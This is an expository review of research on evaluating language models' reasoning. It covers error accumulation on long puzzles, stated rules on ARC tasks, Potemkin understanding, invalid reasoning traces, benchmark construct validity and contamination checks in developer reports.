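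In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution despite its size. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no crossing can break the safety rule. The solution takes 197 crossings, and Gemini's success shows that it could keep up a simple routine for that long. With a boat that holds three people, pairs have to split up, and the solver has to search for a safe order. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty when making it larger also changes the method needed to solve it.

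Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. A short program expresses the whole procedure without requiring the model to carry it out. Writing one is also a standard exercise that the models have almost certainly seen, so a correct answer could be memorized. Shojaee and colleagues raise this objection too, and compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

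### Whether the collapse fits the curve

We can roughly check the formula for compounding errors against DeepSeek-R1's results. The model succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which corresponds to one error in about 150 moves. At the same error rate, it should succeed about 3% of the time at nine disks, and would have more than a 40% chance of failing all of about 25 attempts. R1's collapse at nine disks is therefore about what we would expect from a constant error rate.

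Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out random slips by setting R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words. R1 then failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. But each number of disks has only one starting position, and a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so the test amounts to about one attempt per size. The model can also still make errors without randomness, because its most probable next move can be wrong.

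The position of the first mistake is better evidence. If a solver makes one error in every 100 moves, its first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, whether the puzzle has 10 disks or 12. Compounding errors would therefore produce early mistakes like those Shojaee and colleagues reported. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually got past move 100 with 10 disks and made its first mistake before move 50 with 12, which doesn't fit a constant error rate. With so few attempts at each size, chance could explain part of the gap, but the model may also have approached the larger puzzle differently.

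Raju and Netrapalli found something similar when they tested models on addition. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in all. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.) On ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors followed an erratic pattern, which they think arose because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt forced it to use one method, the pattern became regular.

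Even the regular patterns didn't fit a constant, independent error rate well. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in the model's attention build up over a long text and cause a wrong output only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, $r$, represents the noise, and the other, $q$, the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

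$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both curves set to reach 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, a model can be almost perfect on short problems and then decline steeply as the problems get longer. A tester who estimated $p$ from the short problems would predict much higher scores on the long ones than the model achieves, and might wrongly attribute the difference to a shortcut.

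The formula also fitted a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the move's number in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. This is plausible, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can also fit some gradual declines that have other causes.

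### Why each step gets less reliable

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn almost perfectly right. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy on each turn had stayed at 99%, it would have had an 86% chance.

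The models became less reliable on individual turns as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, so earlier mistakes, real or invented, made later ones more likely.

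Larger models could complete more steps, but they too performed worse after seeing earlier errors. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could complete 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four without writing out its working.

This task involves little more than looking up numbers and adding them, so it could serve as a control for harder tasks. If a model can keep a running total for 255 steps but fails a 255-move puzzle, length alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

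### Catching the slips

If slips cause the collapse, correcting them should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) broke the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into single moves. For each move, their system discarded responses that showed signs of trouble and collected answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

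A simple calculation shows how voting makes this possible. Suppose each vote is independently right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the wrong one wins with a probability of about $(1/99)^k$. With a required lead of four, the chance of getting every move right in a sequence of more than a million is about 99%, compared with effectively zero without voting.

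Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into smaller requests, but without voting, and their model failed at around eight disks. The two systems differed in other ways too, but their results suggest that correcting errors matters more than keeping each answer short. Voting only works when most of the votes are right, so the model in the voting system must have been able to choose the correct next move in nearly every position. The researchers' software divided up the work and counted the votes, so the whole system deserves credit for finishing the puzzle.

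*LEAD* (2026) gives a model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks it to write both the next move and the resulting position. The researchers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a well-chosen one that the model recorded wrongly. If the model chooses well from the position it has written down, even when that position is wrong, it is applying the strategy but losing track of the actual position.

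### Recent models, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that neither could have memorised. A randomly generated rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single output. The rule has many terms. Each term uses three of 12 input digits and equals 1 only if all three are 1. Further digits switch individual terms on or off, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1.

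The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. In each example, it can calculate and cancel out the contribution of the known terms, which leaves the value of the next term. It then looks for three digits that explain those values. There are 220 possibilities, so guessing succeeds less than 0.5% of the time.

The researchers designed the puzzle to rule out shortcuts, then checked the design with simulated solvers. With 31 or more known terms, solvers that ignored either the known terms or the new examples could not find the next term. A solver that used both could find it with any number of terms.

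| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, both models fell almost to the level of guessing. When they could write and run programs, they solved nearly everything, and four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures at 255 terms were server errors.

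Compounding errors could account for much of the collapse. About half of the known terms are active in each example, so a solver that worked through all 32 examples would evaluate about 240 terms at the smallest size and 2,000 at the middle one. An average of one mistake per 600 evaluations would give success rates of about 67% and 3% respectively, close to Opus 4.8's results. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score at the smallest size suggests that its accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, although that score comes from only ten trials.

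The results with code suggest that the collapse happens because the model can't carry out thousands of small calculations in its own text without an error. The method is the same at every size, and a model that writes a working program for 255 terms has evidently worked it out. This conclusion is narrower than that of Koplow and colleagues, who describe the collapse as a failure of reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

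This is stronger evidence than Lawsen's programs for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models were less likely to have seen a ready-made solution. Shojaee and colleagues objected mainly to using tools on puzzles with well-known algorithms, and they accept that tools are valuable when the model has to develop the algorithm itself.

Another experiment with two small Qwen models showed that running the program was essential. After a model solved one step with code, the researchers left its program in view, turned off its ability to run code and asked for the next step. Neither model did better than guessing, even with three chances to revise its answers.

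### Logic puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a larger puzzle mostly means a longer answer. Logic grid puzzles can become much harder while the answer stays short. In the classic example, several people live in a row of houses, and clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where, keeps which pet and so on. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes to assign, the number of possible arrangements is

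$$(N!)^M.$$

*ZebraLogic* (2025) tests language models on logic puzzles of controlled size and reports limits to how far the models' reasoning scales. A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 216 possible arrangements, and one with five houses and five attributes has about 25 billion, although the answer grows only from 9 entries to 25.

The formula for compounding errors is hard to apply here because nobody knows how many steps a solver needs. Using the clues in a good order may take a few dozen deductions, while guessing and backtracking may take thousands. If only the number of entries mattered, a solver that got each entry right 99% of the time would see its accuracy on the full answer fall only from 91% to 78%. A much larger drop would mean that the extra difficulty lay in the search. The cause could be slips in a long search or a poor strategy, and the final answer alone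 wouldn't show which.

### People and long procedures

People also fail on long instances of procedures they understand. Someone who knows how to add can still get a different total each time they add up a page of figures, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know how to add.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes at least 1,023 moves, which would take a person about 17 minutes at one move a second. With real pegs, the person could always see the position and take back a mistake. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* had to write out the whole list of moves with only their own notes to help them. For a fair comparison, testers would have people write out the same list without pegs, and many would probably make a mistake well before the last move. If the models can run code, testers should at least let people use pegs.

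Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually become more reliable as they practise a task, whereas the models became less accurate as they went on. People may improve when they learn a skill over days, but they also get tired and bored during a single long session. Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor Koplow and colleagues gave their puzzles to people. Measuring people's error rates per move at five and eight disks could show whether people stay equally reliable as the puzzle grows, and whether the models' decline is unusual.

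## Studies that ask a system to state its rule or use it another way

If the top and bottom objects in a grid are also the smallest, a solver that removes the smallest objects gives the same answer as one that removes the top and bottom ones. A new variant of the puzzle can show which rule the solver used, but only if a tester thinks to change the sizes. Some researchers therefore ask a system for its rule as well as its answer. Others have it use the rule in another way, such as spotting a wrong answer or working backwards from an output.

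### Stated rules on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues built their comparison of people with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 around this idea. For each of ConceptARC's 480 test inputs, a model had to state a rule in plain English and then give the output grid. One team member put each rule into one of three classes, and another checked the decision:

- **Intended:** the rule uses the idea that the task's designers had in mind.
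- **Unintended:** the rule fits all the examples but relies on something else.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the examples.

Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed on about 85%, so the classes are usable but not always clear-cut.

When the models were given text grids and could not run code, o3 slightly outscored people. Claude's score would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5%, about level with people, if the scoring had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. The main comparison of rules comes from runs in which the models could write and run code. The table shows which rules accompanied the correct grids.

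| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The 90% figure excludes human rules that were unclear or missing. If everyone who wrote an unclear rule had the wrong rule in mind, people would be no better than the models. That is unlikely, because people who have just solved a puzzle may not bother to explain it properly, but the excluded answers make the size of the gap uncertain.

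### One task, four rules

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. A person and the three models described the rule like this:

| Solver | Rule, in brief | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
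| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. It also relied on the order of the digits that stand for colours in the text version. Someone looking at the picture would have no reason to think that green comes before yellow.

An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least common values, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to work. In an invented row with colours coded 2, 5, 7, both rules give 5. If the row is 5, 2, 7, the correct answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

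If models rely on the digits, replacing them should lower accuracy. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues swapped the ten digits for symbols such as ! and & and gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from an average of 23% to 15%. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. But rows of punctuation may also just be harder for the model to read. Changing which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the grids would look as familiar as before.

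### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Beger and colleagues don't count unintended rules as errors, and some of those rules are quite sensible. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell touching a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended because it refers to connected cells instead of containment. But a point is outside a closed shape if you can reach the edge of the grid from it without crossing the shape, so Gemini's rule is close to a definition of "outside". It would fail only in special cases, such as a magenta object thick enough to have cells that touch only other magenta cells.

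Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes is harder to defend. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. The rule would have worked on every test input for that task, so Claude would have received full credit even under all-variants accuracy. But Claude would probably choose the top shape if it were a thin, hollow frame.

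The study's figures also show how often unintended rules led to wrong answers. Combining the figures for correct and incorrect grids gives the share of grids that each model got right with each class of rule.

| | Grids right with an intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% of 275 | 55% of 137 | 35% of 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% of 221 | 54% of 105 | 16% of 147 |
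| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% of 276 | 36% of 70 | 24% of 102 |

Models may use unintended rules more often on hard tasks, which would explain some of the difference. But o3's grid matched its stated rule 98% of the time, so its failures with unintended rules usually came from the rule itself. Nearly half of o3's unintended rules failed on the next grid. Choosing a rule that fits three examples isn't bad reasoning, but the unintended rules were much less reliable than the intended ones.

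People may have avoided such rules partly because they saw pictures, which have no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply that others had treated high scores on that version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the study's results undermine that inference.

### Right rules and wrong grids

With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models could state the intended rule. When o3 could run code, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated 40.0% of the rules. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated 23.5% of the rules, and Claude got 6.9% of the grids right and stated 14.4% of the rules.

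Mistakes in reading or drawing the grid explain much of this gap. The team found errors such as misplaced objects and wrong grid sizes in about half of o3's image answers and three-quarters of Gemini's. Reading and drawing the grid are task demands of the kind Hu and Frank described, and asking for the rule partly avoids them.

But the models also found fewer rules from images than from text, where o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the inputs, Claude for 58% and Gemini for 46%. A model that misreads the examples may never find the rule, so the 40% for o3 could still underestimate its ability to form abstractions.

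### Whether the model used the rule it stated

A model might find an answer one way and then describe another. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with its accompanying grid. The rule and grid matched more than 90% of the time for every model, with both text and images.

A match is weaker evidence when several rules produce the same grid. For the row 2, 5, 7, an answer of 5 matches both "take the middle" and "take the second smallest". The models also had to write the rule before the grid, so they may have made the grid fit a rule that played no part in their earlier reasoning.

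A better test would use a new input for which the stated and intended rules give different answers. If Claude answered 5 for the row 5, 2, 7, we could be fairly confident that it was using its stated rule. People's explanations need the same test because people can also misdescribe how they solved a problem.

### Potemkin understanding

A system can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a rhyme that followed it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

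Their argument concerns why exams work for people. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each piece valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of items $S$ for which

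$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A person who gets every keystone item right must have the concept. Suppose the only mistake people make about haiku is thinking the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. Asking for the definition would then catch everyone who misunderstands. But a model might recite the correct definition and still accept a poem with six syllables in its last line. Mancoridis and colleagues would call that poem a "potemkin".

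A keystone works for language models if every mistaken interpretation they can have is one people can also have, but nothing guarantees this. A fixed test set has the same problem, because the questions only separate the correct interpretation from the mistakes the examiners expected.

To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to do three tasks with each concept it had defined correctly: judge whether examples were valid, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

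The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of their judgments of examples wrong. The paper reports this as 55% because it doubles the error rate on that task, so that guessing would give a rate of 100%.

### Do people understand what they can define?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't reliably show understanding in people either. The post also complains that the study has no human baseline and that doubling the error rate makes the numbers look bigger. The post overcorrects by halving all three rates, since the paper says that it scaled only the rate for judging examples.

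The missing baseline is the most serious of these problems. Many people could explain a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter, and we wouldn't conclude that they had misunderstood it. Writing to a constraint is a separate skill, so failures on those tasks are weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. Judging an example demands less, so the 28% error rate is stronger evidence. But one thing the models had to judge was whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias, and experts may disagree about that.

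The post's author still regards the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, and guesses that people would make errors less often, which seems plausible. Whatever people would score, the experiment shows that a correct definition from one of these models doesn't establish that the model can apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write examples of a concept and then judge their own examples. According to the post, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with only 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Such inconsistency may be much less common in newer models.

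### Five uses of one ARC rule

Three of the researchers who had studied rules on ConceptARC applied the Potemkin idea to ARC in *PotARCin* (September 2026). ARC rules suit this purpose because a model has to infer each rule from a few examples, whereas it could have memorised the definition of a haiku. The test covers the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asks for five uses of each rule. For the rule "objects fall down", they would work like this:

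- **Definition:** write a program that moves the objects in any input grid to the bottom.
- **Classification:** look at five pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule. All five judgments have to be right.
- **Constrained generation:** make up a new pair, with objects in mid-air in the input and at the bottom in the output.
- **Editing:** correct a faulty pair, such as one with an object still floating in the output.
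- **Inversion:** given an output with the objects at the bottom, produce an input that would lead to it. Any suitable starting heights will do.

Programs written for each task check the answers, so nobody has to judge the wording of a rule. Each use starts in a new conversation that repeats the original examples.

The table compares accuracy on the ordinary ARC question with the share of tasks on which a model passed all five uses. It also gives the independence baseline for the five uses.

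| | Output grid | Lowest of the five uses | All five uses | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 42.4% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

Scores fell by 25 to 52 points when models had to succeed at all five uses instead of one, but some drop is inevitable under a stricter requirement. Every model scored 7 to 19 points higher than it would have if its successes on the five uses were independent, so successes clustered on the same tasks, perhaps only because some tasks are easier than others.

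Comparing models is more informative because every model had to pass the same five uses. Kimi had the lowest accuracy on output grids but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax. Gemini and Claude were almost equal on output grids, but Gemini's rate of passing all five uses was 21 points higher. Anyone choosing between these models by their ordinary ARC scores would miss these differences.

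In 84% of the failures on the definition test, the program ran but produced at least one wrong grid, so most failures don't reflect poor coding. Some might, because writing a program is a demanding way to state a rule.

### Testing more uses or repeating one

A system can also pass all five uses once partly by luck. GPT-5.4 passed all five on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were the same in both runs. The researchers then chose 20 tasks where it had passed every use and gave it ten new sets of questions on each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 tasks.

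To test whether five different uses reveal more than five attempts at one use, the researchers compared the two on the same 20 tasks, with five questions either way. Five different uses exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repeating a typical use. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

A difference in this direction can arise just because some uses are harder, even if all five test the same kind of understanding. In an invented example, a model always passes one use and fails another 40% of the time. Testing each use once exposes a failure 40% of the time. Testing a single use twice exposes a failure 32% of the time on average, which is the average of 0% for the easy use and 64% for the hard one.

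More generally, if a model passes use $j$ with probability $q_j$ and its attempts are independent, then

$$1 - q_1q_2q_3q_4q_5 \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{q_1^5 + q_2^5 + q_3^5 + q_4^5 + q_5^5}{5}.$$

The left side is the chance of exposing a failure with five different uses, and the right side is the average chance when repeating a single use. They are equal only if all five uses are equally hard. Under repeated testing, GPT-5.4 failed most often at generating new pairs. When the researchers left that use out, the gap nearly disappeared, with 15.0% for different uses and 14.4% for repetition.

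Testing several uses still makes sense when nobody knows in advance which one a model will do worst on. But the experiment is only weak evidence that the uses reveal different kinds of failure.

### Correct programs, wrong answers

*PotARCin* also reports that models contradicted rules they had written correctly. A program counted as correct if it solved all of the task's original examples and its test input. The researchers ran each correct program on the grids from the model's other answers. The programs' outputs matched 99.1% of the model's right answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones.

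The way the researchers selected the programs almost guarantees that the second figure will be low. A correct program gives the right result on nearly every new grid, so it will disagree with nearly every wrong answer. Even a model that made one mistake in a thousand would get a low figure here.

It is more useful to ask how often a model that had written a correct program went on to give a wrong answer. The study's counts imply the following error rates:

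| | Judging a pair | Generating a pair | Inverting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ARC-AGI-1 | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| All five models, ARC-AGI-1 | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| All five models, new tasks | 19% | 40% | 30% |

These errors are common enough to matter, especially on the new tasks, although the figures there come from far fewer answers. But the models weren't shown their programs when they gave the other answers, so they had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one. Showing a model its own program before asking it to judge the pairs would distinguish trouble applying a rule from trouble finding the same rule twice.

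### New tasks and more time to think

The ARC-AGI-1 training tasks are public, and *PotARCin* cites reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's earlier o3 had trained on them. The researchers therefore wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC. The models got 17% to 64% of the output grids right, but passed all five uses on only 1% to 8% of attempts.

The new tasks may also be harder. The researchers estimate that their difficulty falls between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They kept a task if at least one colleague who hadn't written it could solve it, and they leave a proper human study to future work. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from contamination on the old tasks and how much from extra difficulty on the new ones. People might also find it hard to get all five uses right.

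Models had particular trouble rejecting mistakes made by people. On P-ARC, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people had made, but none of the 64 produced by deliberately damaged programs. The other models accepted 60% to 71% of the human mistakes. People's wrong answers are often nearly right, which makes them a good test of whether a model is applying the exact rule. However, some of these answers may follow another rule that also fits the examples, in which case accepting them would be reasonable.

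The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, because testing five uses of every rule is expensive. Claude could use up to 120,000 tokens for thinking. When the researchers turned its thinking off for one run on ARC-AGI-1, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. More thinking might raise the other models' scores too, so these results may not show what they can do at their best settings.

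### Correct answers with invalid working

The long working that reasoning models write out might be a better record of how they reached an answer than a one-sentence rule. Working in ordinary language is hard to check automatically, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used artificial word problems in which a program can check every step in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). They trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, on correct worked solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23.

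One problem is to find the total number of organs in a salt marsh. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 18 of one organ and 21 of another. All the arithmetic wraps round at 23, like hours on a clock, so 18 + 21 is 16 instead of 39, and 21 × 16 is 14. The checking program confirms that each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid working |
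|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A correct answer was therefore good evidence of valid working on problems like those in training, but much weaker evidence on longer ones. On problems with 23 operations, the model gave 750 correct answers with invalid working. The checker couldn't parse 352 of these, and 377 used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of those 377, the substitution left the value unchanged. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer.

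The 31.6% probably overstates how often the reasoning was bad. In the manatee problem, the number of one organ equals the number of manatees in the marsh. A model that used the manatee count in place of the organ count would fail the check, even though the substitution is valid algebra. Rescue by zero is also unusually common in these problems, because about 15% of the answers are zero. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to leading models.

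Another experiment in the study gives stronger evidence that a model's working can be irrelevant to its answer. The researchers trained a model on working copied from unrelated problems. It answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations correctly, although none of its working was valid. A model trained to answer without any working got 88%, so the copied working evidently didn't help. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on copied working got 17%, about what it would get by always answering zero, while a model trained on correct working got 83%.

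Longer problems therefore seem to require useful working, but it need not be readable. When the researchers scrambled roughly the first fifth of each worked solution in training, the resulting model still scored 84% on problems with 20 operations. It had learned to produce the scrambled text, so none of its working passed the check.

Even valid, concise working can make a model seem to plan more than it does. Models trained on correct solutions almost never calculated quantities they didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But in training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. Puduppully and colleagues changed only the question, so that it asked for a randomly chosen quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps led towards the quantity in the original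 question. The model still usually stopped where it should, so it wasn't simply calculating everything, but some of its apparent planning depended on the question asking for the last quantity.

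## Reviews of evaluation practice, and how to combine the tests

Several of the experiments described so far had no human scores, and others reported differences that chance could explain. Both problems are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

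### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review is about construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how strongly a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, RAVEN scores became much weaker evidence of abstract reasoning after a network scored highly using only the answer choices.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are approximate.

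Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured it. None of the review's questions covered robustness testing, so there is no count of the papers that did it. Mitchell's claim in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that almost all benchmark studies report only accuracy may well be right, but the review can't be used to check it. The review's checklist does recommend including variations of test items. The review also suggests rewording GSM8K's questions, although it describes GSM8K as generally valid for grade-school maths.

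### Different labels, similar rankings

One way to check construct validity is to compare how tests rank models. Tests of the same ability should agree more than tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

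The capability result doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure a single ability. The open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the larger ones could have been better at two separate things, just as older children tend to have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies.

In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. Since 1959, psychologists have been able to separate the effects of concept and format by measuring every concept with every method. Existing benchmarks don't fit this design, but someone building a new test can follow it.

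### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell's essay gives six principles for testing cognitive abilities, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. **Watch for your own tendency to see human traits in other things.** What looks like a smile on a monkey signifies terror.
2. **Doubt hypotheses, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.** Pfungst did this when he varied whether the questioner knew the answer.
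3. **Create new variations to test robustness and generalisation.** The 2021 proposal belongs here.
4. **Be curious about the mechanism.** Asking for a stated rule is a first step.
5. **Distinguish performance from competence.** Piaget thought that infants who don't search for a hidden toy believe it no longer exists. They may instead forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.
6. **Analyse failures and welcome negative results.** GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent.

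Her 2026 review, *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, uses two case studies to argue for testing robustness and investigating how systems solve tasks. Its principles are good advice, but they don't specify sample sizes or how to combine results, so a tester still has to design the experiment.

### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several checks for contamination. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 83.2% on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and 85.1% on new variants Anthropic had held out. The higher score on the variants is reassuring if they are as hard as the originals, but easier variants could hide the effect of memorisation. Anthropic left out another image test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equally hard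 variants were difficult to make.

Testing on a new exam avoids some of this trouble. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised those problems, although it may have seen similar ones.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but acknowledged concerns that earlier exposure to the flaws might have affected the results. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. Memorisation could explain much of that drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Having security experts attempt both sets would help to separate these explanations.

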